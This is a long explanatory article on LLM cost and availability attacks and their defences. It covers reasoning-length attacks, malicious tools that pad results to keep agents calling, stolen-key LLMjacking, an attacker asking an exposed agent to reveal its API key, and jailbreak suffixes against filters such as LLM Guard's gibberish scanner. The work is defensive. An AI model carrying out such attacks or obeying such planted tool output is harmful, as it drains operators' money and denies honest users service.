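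The likely reason is that the server could generate only between 21 and 43 tokens per second. If every reply reaches the limit, ten prompts a minute require 171 tokens per second at a limit of 1,024, 43 at 256 and 21 at 128. A server with ten times the capacity could have handled the same attack with a limit of 1,024. The result mainly shows that this server was too small for the traffic, although Li and colleagues take it as evidence that reasonable output limits don't work. Gu and colleagues note more generally that an increase in a model's workload causes a system failure only under certain conditions, such as too little spare capacity.

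Liu and colleagues found a clear benefit from lower limits when they simulated a larger server, which had eight A100 processors and handled one request at a time. Attacks made up 10% of requests. Lowering the limit from about 32,000 tokens to about 4,000 cut the attacks' share of computing time from 64.3% to 27.4%. It also reduced the loss of replies to honest users from about half to 28.5%. But all the honest requests were short factual questions, so the simulation hardly measured the harm a low limit can do.

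Operators who run their own servers can also share out processing time instead of cutting replies short. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that paused each request after 1,024 tokens and put it at the back of the queue. This kept the service running during an attack from one user. Honest users with long requests still got complete answers but waited longer. The scheduler would work less well against several attackers at once, because their requests would fill the queue.

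### Cut-off answers

A limit of 1,024 tokens would be a poor choice for most reasoning models. Four of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged more than that on short factual questions, counting reasoning tokens. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the user sees no answer and the operator still pays. Many users will then ask again, which doubles the cost and will probably fail the same way.

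Miao and colleagues found that an attack reduced the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because replies reached the 16,384-token maximum before the model gave a final answer. They measured this only for questions under attack, but an honest user whose problem needs more tokens than the limit allows would also get a reply cut off before the final answer.

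A reasoning budget, where a provider offers one, limits the hidden reasoning separately, so the model has to start its answer before it runs out of tokens. With 8,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the answer, a reply costs at most $0.18 at the price above. For a user who only needs a reasonable answer, this is better than a single limit of 9,000 tokens. However, stopping the reasoning early may produce a wrong answer that looks complete, whereas a cut-off answer is obviously incomplete. The risk is greatest for hard problems. The competition problems took 12,338 reasoning tokens on average, so a budget of 8,000 would interrupt many of them.

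The budget has to be a hard limit, because an instruction to be brief may not stop the attack. Miao and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model to keep its reasoning short, and the attack on the arithmetic problems still produced 5,088 tokens on average, 12 times the normal length. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 70.4% to 34.6%. Gu and colleagues draw a related distinction between caps on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage and caps on the results that leave it. By that standard, a limit that counts only the visible answer gives a reasoning model almost no protection, because the model has already done the compute-heavy reasoning.

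Timeouts are easier to set up because they don't require token counts, but they control costs less precisely. A fast model can generate far more tokens in a minute than a slow one. Timeouts also become stricter when a server is busy. In the simulation by Miao and colleagues, the attack reduced generation speed from 79 to 60 tokens per second. If those speeds apply to each reply, a 60-second timeout allows about 4,700 tokens normally but only 3,600 during the attack, so more honest users would lose their answers. The application must also cancel the request when time runs out. If it only stops waiting, the model may continue generating, and the operator may have to pay for a reply that nobody receives.

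For most services, it makes sense to base a hard output limit on the lengths of past replies, set a separate, lower limit for reasoning, and use a timeout only as a backup for requests that hang. A help assistant might need a total of 2,000 tokens per reply, while a mathematics tutor might need 20,000 and should allow fewer requests per day. If a reply reaches the limit, the application should notify the user, offer to continue, and count the continuation against the user's daily allowance.

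## Tool-calling agents that pay for the same text repeatedly

So far, each cost has come from a single request and its reply. An agent, which is a language model that can use tools such as a search engine or a database, may need dozens of requests to finish one job. The model writes out the name of a tool and the input for it. The software around the model, called the host, runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

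The model keeps no state between calls, so the host often sends the whole conversation each time, as most chat applications do. This includes every tool result so far, and the provider charges for all of it as input. Some providers store the conversation so that the host only sends what is new, but this doesn't reduce the number of billed tokens. OpenAI, for example, bills all the earlier input tokens in the conversation as input again.

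*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker can exploit this repeated billing. The attacker needs control of one tool that the agent already uses, and makes it return a plausible but padded result with a reason to call it again, such as a further page of results. The attacker doesn't need the victim's API key, and the user may have typed only a short, ordinary question. A malicious user can also cause a loop directly, with a request that has no natural end, so the agent keeps making paid calls. *MCP-38* (2026) includes this case in its catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

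### How the bill grows

Suppose that every call contains the same P tokens of instructions and question, and that each tool result adds T tokens. The first call has P tokens of input, the next P + T, the one after that P + 2T, and so on. Over N calls,

total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

With 20 calls, 1,000 tokens at the start and 2,000 tokens per result, the input totals 20,000 + 380,000 = 400,000 tokens, or $1.60 at Claude Opus 5.5's input price. The largest call has only 39,000 tokens. The model received 38,000 tokens of tool results, and the provider billed each of them ten times on average. The real total would be somewhat higher, because the host normally sends back the model's earlier messages as well.

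The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so 40 calls would use 1.6 million tokens and cost $6.40. A limit on the user's message doesn't help, since that message may have only ten tokens. Even a limit of 40,000 tokens on the complete prompt would allow the first 20 calls.

Many providers discount input they have recently processed. Mistral, for example, charges a tenth of its normal price for it. If a discount of that size applied to every repeated token, the 20 calls would cost about $0.30 instead of $1.60. But operators can't count on saving that much. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the discount cut costs by 50.2% at Mistral and by 0.9% at another provider, Groq.

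### What the attacks cost

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on models from six families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, and recorded the token counts that the providers reported. In the worst session, the total input was 14,293 times the first call's input.

Like the ratios of output to prompt length, this ratio is high partly because the starting text was short. Each attack began with a message of only 2 to 10 tokens. If the first call had 100 tokens in total, a ratio of 14,293 would mean about 1.4 million tokens. Harmless sessions also had ratios far above 1, with medians between 24 and 55 for five of the six families.

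The dollar figures are more useful. Among the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, the median cost was $0.72 and the highest $3.40, while none of the nine harmless sessions with a price cost more than $0.025. The attack sessions had limits on turns and spending, so an agent without them could cost more. However, the nine harmless sessions were evidently small jobs. In a later experiment by the same team, harmless jobs with ten steps cost about $0.10 each, even on an inexpensive model, so a long legitimate job can cost as much as some of the attacks.

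Some models ended the attacks early. With the simplest attack, the median ratio was 5,778 for GPT-4o but only 40 for Llama 3.3, slightly below Llama 3.3's median for harmless sessions. Ending early isn't reliable protection, because another attack on Llama 3.3 usually ended after a single call but once reached a ratio of 2,436.

An operator could avoid the repeated charges by deleting old tool results, but the agent often needs them. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all results in full, deleting earlier ones, and replacing them with short summaries of facts, which ordinary software wrote without another model call. On tasks that required earlier results, agents on each of two services completed only 2 of 12 when those results were deleted, but 10 and 11 of 12 with summaries. On a separate set of tasks with padded results, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives.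 These sessions were short and cost a fraction of a cent, so the squared term stayed small, and the saving should be larger in long sessions. Summaries probably worked well partly because the tasks depended on clearly defined facts, which are easier to extract with ordinary software than the important points of a contract.

### Accidental overruns

Agents also run up bills like these without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed overruns from public bug reports on 21 agent projects, dated 2023 to April 2026. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the step that condenses the conversation. The most expensive case cost about $2,150. The overruns recur across projects, but Khan found the reports by searching for words such as "runaway" and "budget", so they can't be used to estimate how common overruns are.

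The most common cause was an agent that kept retrying a failed step. Retry loops account for 27 of 110 entries in a wider collection, which also includes requests for missing safeguards. This count is rough because the two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Other entries involve conversations that grew too large. In one, software inserted an image into the prompt as text, which took up 254,201 tokens and exceeded the model's context window. The text would have fit in a million-token window, but it would have cost about $1 at Opus 5.5's price and been charged again on every later call.

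The journalist Reed Albergotti describes a similar accident of his own in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). While he was travelling, OpenAI's coding agent Codex got into a loop and reviewed the same data again and again. Automatic top-ups charged him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times, until he had paid almost $500. OpenAI gave no refund. According to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, the head of a software company spent $1,000 on a coding agent in one weekend, also with automatic top-ups. A prepaid balance caps spending because the service stops when the money runs out, but automatic top-ups remove that protection.

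### Four limits on the host

Zhang and colleagues propose that the host check four things before it sends a tool result back to the model: the size of the prompt, its growth since the previous call, the number of repeated tool calls, and the total spent so far. They tested three settings.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per turn / per session | 8,000 / 20,000 | 20,000 / 50,000 | 100,000 / 200,000 |
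| Growth since the previous call, in tokens | 5,000, or 2 times the first prompt | 10,000, or 3 times the first prompt | 50,000, or 10 times the first prompt |
| Tool turns in a row / total tool calls | 3 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 |
| Total spending | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth limit uses the comparison with the first prompt only if the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. Without this minimum, almost any tool result would trigger the limit after a very short question.

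An attacker who avoids one limit tends to run into another. A tool that returns small results stays below the growth limit but needs more calls to do the same damage. A tool that gets the model to write long answers adds less to the input, but those answers also count toward the spending limit. In the earlier example, each result adds 2,000 tokens, so the growth limit never triggers. The moderate limit on tool turns would stop the agent after five calls and 25,000 input tokens, which would cost $0.10 instead of $1.60 at Opus 5.5's price. The spending limit would take effect at about the same point.

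The team replayed 41 recorded attacks against the limits, and all three settings stopped every one. The growth limit had the largest effect. Without it, five of the six types of attack continued until the fourth to sixth turn instead of the second or third, and cost 4 to 15 times as much before another limit stopped them.

A recording can't adapt to a defence, so the team also built seven sequences using knowledge of the moderate thresholds. The most expensive cost $0.105 before a limit stopped it. This result is less informative than it looks, because a working $0.10 spending limit caps any session at $0.10 plus the cost of the call that crosses it, whatever the attacker does.

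The moderate growth limit wrongly flagged 2 of 1,050 harmless test runs. A fixed maximum of 20,000 tokens per prompt flagged none. It also stopped all six types of attack, but later, after an average of 26% of each attack's cost had accrued, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit that also flagged no harmless runs. The fixed maximum is probably good enough for an operator who wants one simple check in addition to a spending cap. It works like LLM Guard's token limit, except that the host applies it to the complete prompt before every call.

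Few public projects seem to have any of these limits. Zhang and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 repositories of MCP servers and connection software and found signs of at least one limit in 71, or 1.9%. None had all four. However, the limits belong in the host that calls the model, and an MCP server provides tools, so the scan is weak evidence of how many agents run without limits. It suggests that a host shouldn't rely on its tools to enforce them.

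### Spending caps and unfinished tasks

Limits that are low enough to stop attacks early can also stop legitimate work. The moderate limit of five tool turns in a row interrupted all 60 harmless jobs in one test, because each needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then applied this limit only when the conversation was also growing suspiciously. The new version interrupted none of the 60 jobs, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But now that the jobs could run longer, the $0.10 spending cap interrupted seven of them.

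The team's solution was to raise the agent's spending cap as it made progress. They compared this policy with a fixed cap of $0.10 on 24 harmless tasks, each with ten milestones, using Mistral Small 4. The progress-based cap rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The host checked the milestones, so a progress report from the model or a tool could not raise the cap.

The agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks under the flexible cap, where spending depended on progress, and 13 under the fixed cap, which interrupted nine tasks. The flexible cap cost more per session on average (11.3 cents compared with 9.9) but less per completed task (about 12 cents compared with 18), because an interrupted task costs money and produces nothing.

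This doesn't show that tying money to progress is better than setting a higher cap. The flexible policy allowed up to $0.16, and a fixed cap of $0.16 might have completed just as many tasks. Unlike a higher fixed cap, checking progress should keep the extra money from an attacker who keeps the agent busy without advancing the task, but the comparison included no attacks to test this. It also covered only one model, and its tasks had exact answers that the host could check, which most real work lacks. An operator without such checks could ask the user for approval when a session reaches its cap, as long as the host saves the work so far.

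The right cap depends on the model's price as well as the task. Ten cents buys about 667,000 input tokens at Mistral Small 4's price of $0.15 per million, but only 25,000 at Opus 5.5's. Zhang and colleagues say operators should set their own thresholds instead of copying the experimental ones.

If a malicious tool uses up the budget, the user gets no answer, and retrying with the same tool will probably fail too. Recording how much of each session's input came from each tool would help the operator find and remove the malicious one.

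### Making a cap hold

A cap on the number of calls is a poor substitute for a cap on spending, because the cost of a call varies so much. Khan gave several agent frameworks a job that kept retrying, with a budget of about half a cent. Limits on the number of steps let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the budget. Tools that added up the cost after each call did better but still didn't block the call that exceeded the budget.

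To avoid this, the host can estimate the highest possible cost of each call before making it, then either set that amount aside or refuse the call if the remaining budget doesn't cover it. Khan's software did this and stayed within budget in every live test. However, its standard estimates were four to six times the actual cost, so it refused some calls that the budget could have covered. In one test with a $0.05 cap, it stopped after spending $0.0404 and completing 22 of 40 small tasks. An operator could get closer to the cap with a more accurate estimate, which took about one to two seconds per call in Khan's tests.

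Agents that work in parallel can also overspend a shared budget. If three agents check the balance at the same time, each may find enough money for its own call, but the three calls together exceed the cap. In Khan's trials, this happened in all 30 runs without protection and in none of the 30 runs where each agent had to reserve its share before the next could check.

It also matters who can change the spending limits. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* relays the security company OX Security's account of how one of its developers used up the monthly budget for the coding tool Cursor within hours. He then found that he could raise the company's limit to more than $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator. The spending limits were also off by default.

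Companies often cap spending by the month, which is too long a period to catch a loop. According to Mint's *Companies are scrambling to curtail soaring AI costs*, Uber limits employees to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool. That cap would not have stopped either the $500 or the $1,000 accident, and the second would have left the employee with only $500 for the rest of the month. A lower cap on each session would have stopped the loop sooner and left most of the monthly allowance unspent.

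## Stolen API keys and six-figure bills

The length limits, gibberish filters and session caps described so far all run in the operator's own software. A thief with a stolen API key can bypass them by sending requests straight to the provider from any computer. The provider checks that the key is valid, processes the request and charges the key's owner. Red Sky Alliance, a threat-intelligence company, points out that Amazon's interface cannot distinguish a call made with stolen but valid Amazon credentials from legitimate use.

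Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Three incidents from 2026 have enough published detail to compare. A developer at a small Mexican software firm described one on Reddit, and Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relays the account. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported its own case. The largest comes from *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 by the Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

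| Victim | Period | Amount | Average per hour | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican firm with three developers | 48 hours, February 11–12 | $82,314 | $1,715 | The developer's own account |
| METR | Three weeks, after a theft in March | About $600,000 | About $1,200 | METR's estimate of what donated credits were worth |
| Unnamed organisation | Less than eight hours | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000, if all charges fell in this period | Google's investigation |

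### The Mexican firm

The firm normally spent about $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. The developer described a 455-fold spike, which compares two days' spending with a normal month's. Daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, and the thief used up a normal month's spending about every six minutes.

A hard monthly spending cap of $500, almost three times the usual bill, would have stopped the charges within 20 minutes. The firm's own software would also have lost access to Gemini until someone replaced the key and raised the cap.

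According to Tom's Hardware, Google offered business customers weaker controls at the time. Users of its AI Studio could limit requests per day or per minute, and users of its Vertex AI cloud service could set budget alerts. A request limit controls costs only roughly, and an alert doesn't stop the spending. If the alert had arrived at midnight and nobody had read it until 8 a.m., the thief could have spent another $13,700. The developer asked for spending caps on each API and a temporary freeze when usage becomes extreme.

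It is unclear how the thief got the key, but Techzine describes one possible route. The company Truffle Security found 2,863 active Google keys on the public internet that also worked for Gemini. Developers had created many of them for services such as Google Maps, where a key can be visible in a website's code. If someone later adds Gemini to the same project, the old key can work for Gemini too. Restricting every key to the services it needs prevents this without inconveniencing honest users, but it doesn't help if a thief steals a key that the firm uses for Gemini.

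Google said it had begun to detect and block attempts to use Gemini with leaked keys, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*. It also referred the firm to its shared responsibility model, under which customers must protect their own keys. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that, according to the firm, Google had not offered to reduce the bill. The firm had been charged $82,314 at that point but may have ended up paying less.

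### METR's donated credits

METR's key was on a server that one researcher had rented to run AI agents. The researcher had put the agents' control page behind a Google login, but a bug in the page's AI-written code silently disabled the login, leaving the page open to the public for several days. An attacker found the page and asked an agent to reveal its API key.

A request like that can be one short sentence in ordinary English, so a length limit or gibberish filter in front of the agent would probably have let it through. It would have been safer to keep the key in a separate program that makes the calls, where the agent can't read it.

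The attacker then used the key for three weeks. A theft averaging about $28,600 a day would be obvious at most organisations, but METR regularly runs evaluations that use huge numbers of tokens. If an organisation normally uses $100,000 of tokens a day, a theft of this size would raise the total by 29%, and one large experiment could do the same.

Rate-limit errors didn't alert METR to the theft either. A thief's heavy use can push an account over its rate limit, causing the provider to reject the owner's requests too. But METR's staff were used to spurious rate-limit errors from testing unreleased models, and not all of them could see on the usage dashboard when the provider was rejecting requests. METR also wasn't paying for the tokens, so there was no natural limit on spending, and METR says there was no way at the time to set one on keys like this.

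A separate key for the researcher's server would have made the theft easier to spot, because $28,600 a day would stand out against the normal use of one small project. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where possible and now monitors for unusual key usage. Some providers let customers restrict a key to certain network addresses. This stops most thieves but might have failed here, because the attacker also had lasting access to the server and could have sent the requests from there.

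A low cap on METR's whole account would have been less practical, since it could have stopped a legitimate evaluation halfway through. The model's developer could instead have released the credits weekly, with more available on request. This would have limited the loss to the current week's credits and forced someone to ask why the credits had run out.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss. The developer paid to run the models, which probably cost less than the list price.

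### Resale of stolen access

Google found that the people who break into a company's accounts and the people who sell the access are often different. The sellers run LLM mixers, which pool stolen keys and resell access to subscribers. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, the case that cost nearly $1 million involved a mixer called Jet Night. It charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes that Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

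The resellers would have had to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to bring in what this one victim lost. They probably earned much less, but they didn't pay for the tokens, so they had little reason to use them sparingly.

The attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or at least 17 per second. The cost averaged about $2 per call, which is surprisingly high. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, $2 pays for 250,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Coding agents can make calls that large late in a long session, but that is a lot for an average call.

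The charges may also include calls from outside the eight hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google as saying that charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day and that cumulative charges at some organisations reached $1 million. This wording suggests that the loss of nearly $1 million built up over more than one working day, so the true average is probably below $2.

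Even so, these calls cost far more than an ordinary application would allow. If an application limited input to 4,096 tokens and output to 1,024 tokens, then 500,000 calls would cost at most about $18,400 at Opus 5.5's prices, plus the cost of any text the application adds.

Revoking a stolen key ends one victim's losses but doesn't put the reseller out of business. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had revoked their keys, and then presumably found new keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, says underground sellers offer access to AI models at discounts of up to 97%, and that some promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account.

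Keys can also leak through a supplier. In August 2026, a breach at the hosting platform Zeabur exposed customers' keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and attackers used them at the customers' expense, according to the OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026). After a similar breach at Braintrust, which also stores customers' AI keys, SecurityWeek reported that one customer was known to be affected and three others had suspicious spikes in usage. Customers can do little except have a cap in place before a breach and replace their keys quickly after it.

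None of this shows how common key theft is or how much it typically costs. Google's findings draw on Mandiant's incident-response work across several cloud and LLM providers (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). Companies usually call in investigators after they notice something serious, so small thefts are probably underrepresented. Thefts from heavy users may be missing as well. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told the Financial Times that this is an especially good time for hackers to go unnoticed, because companies are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use. Red Sky Alliance cites more than 35,000 attack sessions in a single campaign, but this number doesn't show how many succeeded or what they cost.

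### Limits that still work after a break-in

Someone using a stolen key bypasses the operator's software, so only limits set at the provider still apply. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* lists Google's recommendations, including budget limits, spending alerts, request limits for each model, and separate keys for different models and environments. With separate keys, someone who steals the key to a simple tool can't use it to run the most expensive models. Each key can also have its own cap, so a thief who uses up one cap doesn't shut down everything else.

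A provider's standard rate limits are usually too generous to prevent a large bill from a stolen key. OpenAI's highest tier allows $400 of input a minute, or $24,000 an hour, not counting output.

Caps on single keys or accounts may not be enough if the intruder controls the victim's cloud account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google on an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the billing page to track the victim's charges. A cap on the whole project's spending would still apply unless the intruder could raise it, so very few people, and no automated accounts, should be able to change it.

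In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruder turned on AI services that had been switched off. A company that doesn't use LLMs can therefore receive a large bill for them, and it is unlikely to have set a cap or an alert for a service it never used. The best protection against this is to deny most accounts permission to enable AI services. Google also advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security event, which can reveal the break-in before the charges build up.

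Spending alerts can miss the early signs of a stolen key. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. An alert for a key's first use from an unfamiliar location might catch such a test, but it would also go off whenever an employee travels or a company moves its servers.

A gateway between the applications and the provider doesn't solve the problem either, because a thief with the provider's key can bypass it. In one of Google's cases, an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

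Some providers log affected users out and remove their stored payment cards when they detect abuse, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*. This limits the damage even if the customer never set a cap, but a false alarm would interrupt an honest customer's service.

### Free work from support chatbots

People can also use a company's models without stealing a key, such as by getting a shop's support chatbot to write code for them. Google describes this as a low-level form of resource theft. Because these users have no key, each request goes through the operator's application and all of its limits apply.

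The limits in the earlier example, 200 requests a day with up to 4,096 input and 1,024 output tokens each, cap the cost of one user at about $12 a day. Running up the Mexican firm's bill in two days would take about 3,400 accounts, each using its full allowance.

Length limits don't detect unrelated work, however. A request for a short program may have fewer tokens than a customer's complaint about a late delivery, and a gibberish filter would pass it because it is normal English. The limits do make the chatbot less useful as a free coding assistant, since a long program doesn't fit into 1,024 tokens and the user eventually runs out of requests.

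The operator can also tell the model to decline unrelated requests. A brief refusal costs only about 2.5 cents at Opus 5.5's prices when the application adds 6,000 tokens to a short question.

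## LLM Guard's gibberish scanner

LLM Guard, the archived toolkit that contains the TokenLimit scanner, also has a scanner that flags gibberish in both prompts and replies. Protect AI added it in March 2024 in response to a fault in ChatGPT, not an attack. According to Protect AI's *Preventing LLM Meltdowns with LLM Guard*, OpenAI had introduced a bug while trying to improve its service, which made the software pick slightly wrong tokens on some hardware. Some users got replies that turned into gibberish halfway through or repeated one phrase until the end.

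Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner*, the documentation for the version that scans prompts, says the danger is that nonsense slows a service down or exploits unspecified vulnerabilities. It doesn't mention adversarial suffixes. Many of these look like gibberish, so an operator might still expect the scanner to catch them, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### How the scanner decides

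The scanner passes the text to a classifier that anyone can download. PromptLayer's *autonlp-Gibberish-Detector-492513457* lists the classifier at 67 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny for a language model today. It is a version of DistilBERT, a model that labels text rather than generating it. Jindal (2021), who trained the classifier, defines four labels in *Gibberish Detector*.

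| Label | Meaning | Jindal's example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the single words mean nothing | dfdfer fgerfow2e0d qsqskdsd djksdnfkff swq. |
| Word salad | Real words that mean nothing together | 22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai |
| Mild gibberish | Errors in grammar or word choice that obscure the meaning | Madhur study in a teacher |
| Clean | A complete, meaningful sentence | I love this website |

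The classifier gives each of its four labels a probability, and these add up to 1. The scanner then turns them into one score and compares it with a threshold. Protect AI doesn't explain this step for gibberish, but Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner* explains it for a related scanner. In that scanner, if the most probable label is bad, the score is that label's probability. Otherwise, the score is 1 minus the probability of the good label.

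The gibberish scanner probably works the same way. If so, it can miss gibberish when the probability is split among several gibberish labels. Suppose a text gets 0.40 for word salad, 0.30 for noise, 0.20 for mild gibberish and 0.10 for clean. The three gibberish labels add up to 0.90, but the score is only 0.40, so the text would pass a threshold of 0.5. Using the sum as the score would avoid this.

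All three apparently count as gibberish by default, since Protect AI tells operators who have trouble with mild gibberish to change the list of labels. Neither the documentation nor the changelog gives the default threshold. Protect AI raised it in May 2024, two months after the scanner's release, to reduce false positives. An operator should set the threshold explicitly, so that an update can't change it unnoticed.

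Protect AI's example classifies the whole text at once. Some of the toolkit's scanners can also check each sentence separately, and Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner* suggests that switching between the two methods may improve accuracy on longer prompts. A similar gibberish check from Guardrails AI works sentence by sentence in its example, with a threshold of 0.5.

Checking by sentence should make a suffix easier to find, because less ordinary text surrounds it. But it also gives the classifier more chances to be wrong about a harmless prompt. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of clean sentences, and one flagged sentence is enough to reject a prompt, a harmless 20-sentence prompt has about an 18% chance of rejection (assuming the errors are independent).

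Long prompts are a more serious problem, because DistilBERT can process at most 512 tokens, or about 380 English words. Jindal's sample code cuts off anything beyond the maximum. LLM Guard began to do the same for its scanners in November 2023, before the gibberish scanner existed, so this scanner probably does it too. If so, with whole-text matching it would never process a suffix at the end of a long prompt, however obvious the gibberish. The operator can prevent this by splitting the prompt into pieces of fewer than 512 tokens and scanning every piece.

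### What the 97.36% measures

Jindal reports an accuracy of 97.36%, which is the share of texts in a validation set from Jindal's own dataset that received the correct label out of four. Several of the published averages are identical to the last decimal, which suggests that the set had the same number of texts for each label. The smallest set that fits the figures has 6,052 texts, with 1,513 per label and 160 errors.

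The accuracy doesn't give a false positive rate. That rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 160 errors were clean texts labelled as gibberish, to 10.6%, if all of them were. Some of the errors probably confused one kind of gibberish with another, which makes no difference to a filter that rejects all three kinds. Jindal's figure also doesn't account for LLM Guard's threshold. LLM Guard flags a text only above a set confidence level, so it should flag fewer clean texts than the labels alone would, and miss more gibberish.

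It gives no detection rate for adversarial suffixes either. Jindal published the classifier in 2021, two years before Zou and colleagues published GCG, so its training data can't include GCG suffixes. The classifier may well flag many of them, because random-looking fragments resemble noise or word salad. But nearly all of Jindal's examples are either entirely nonsense or entirely clean, whereas a suffix follows a request in ordinary English. If the request is long and the suffix short, "clean" may still be the most probable label for the whole prompt.

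Optimised gibberish also differs from random typing, even if people can't tell them apart. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, studied nonsense prompts that a search had optimised to make a model produce a chosen text. These prompts often made the chosen text more probable than natural prompts did. Such a search may favour patterns that are rare in keyboard mashing, so a classifier trained on keyboard mashing may not recognise them. The classifier is also public, so an attacker can test a suffix against it before an attack.

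No one seems to have independently tested the classifier on any kind of text. Jindal claims it is more accurate than hand-written rules, at 60% to 80%, but cites no experiment for those numbers. To measure the detection rate for suffixes, a tester would have to attach known suffixes to requests of different lengths and scan them at the scanner's actual threshold, then repeat this with suffixes optimised against the scanner.

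### Harmless text that looks like nonsense

Protect AI warns that the classifier sometimes flags valid text as mild gibberish. It suggests raising the threshold or removing that label from the list. Removing the label is probably better for an operator who mainly wants to stop suffixes, since most GCG suffixes are too garbled to pass for a sentence with bad grammar. Jindal's own example for chatbots similarly rejects only noise and word salad.

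There also seem to be no published results for odd but harmless input, such as code, product numbers and typing errors. Jindal's definitions suggest that some of it would be labelled gibberish. A serial number fits the description of noise. "Waterproof boots black 43 wide", a normal query for a shop's assistant, has the same form as Jindal's example of word salad. Somebody still learning English might write "Madhur study in a teacher". Labelling these texts gibberish would be correct under Jindal's definitions, but the operator would lose a customer. Better training wouldn't fix that, because the labels describe how well-formed a text is, not whether a service should answer it.

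The labels make more sense for cleaning data than for screening chat prompts. *Better Gibberish Detection with GPT-2* (daveshap, 2020) used the same three kinds of nonsense to sort machine-written sentences for a dataset. Its examples of mild gibberish include the grammatical but absurd sentence "India was once the most powerful strawberry on the planet." Rejecting a good sentence does little harm there because the software can generate another. A chat service that rejects a good prompt turns away a person, who may only have wanted help with a surreal poem.

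Both Protect AI and Jindal specify English text, so a service whose users write in other languages shouldn't rely on the scanner. LLM Guard has separate scanners that detect a prompt's language and whether it contains code, and an operator could use them to exempt non-English prompts and prompts with code from the gibberish check. But an exemption for code might let some suffixes through, because many contain bits of code.

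flowxai offers a newer detector that covers 26 languages. It has no label for mild gibberish and looks for noise, word salad and repetition. In flowxai's own test, it found every piece of gibberish in 20 of the languages, but the test had only about 30 pieces per language. Even with no misses in 30, the true miss rate could be as high as 10%. The lowest detection rate was 90%, for Croatian, which comes to 3 misses out of 29.

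An operator can use the same arithmetic to estimate the false positive rate. If the scanner flags none of 300 typical harmless prompts, the rate is probably below 1%, and if it flags none of 3,000, the rate is probably below 0.1%. The service's own past prompts are best for this because they contain its users' actual part numbers, languages and spelling. Since LLM Guard only returns a flag, the operator can also run the scanner on live traffic for a few weeks and record what it would have rejected.

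### A filter trained on suffixes

A classifier trained on real suffixes should be better at finding them. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) describes one that removes the suffix and sends the rest of the prompt to the model. A model with good safety training should then refuse a harmful request.

The filter first uses a small model to split the prompt into segments of about a sentence each. This model doesn't depend on punctuation, which is useful because suffixes are full of stray punctuation. A second model, based on BERT, the larger predecessor of DistilBERT, then labels each segment as ordinary text or part of a suffix. Two rules correct likely mistakes. If a flagged segment has unflagged segments on both sides, the filter keeps it, because Khachaturov and Mullins found that real suffixes rarely appear in the middle of ordinary text. The filter also keeps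 any segment containing only the word "question" or "answer". It then deletes the remaining flagged segments or, in another setting, raises an error so that the application can reject the prompt.

Khachaturov and Mullins trained the BERT classifier on harmless instructions with suffixes attached. They had 419,429 different suffixes, some from GCG and others from AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write them, and kept about 15% for the final test. On those, the classifier had an F1 score of 98.4%. (F1 combines the share of suffix segments that it found with the share of its flags that were correct.)

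They then tested the whole filter with harmful requests that were not in the training data. They tried each request with 20 suffixes and counted the attack as successful if any suffix worked.

| Model under attack | Source of suffixes | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | AmpleGCG-plus, a newer version | 93.1% | 4.0% |
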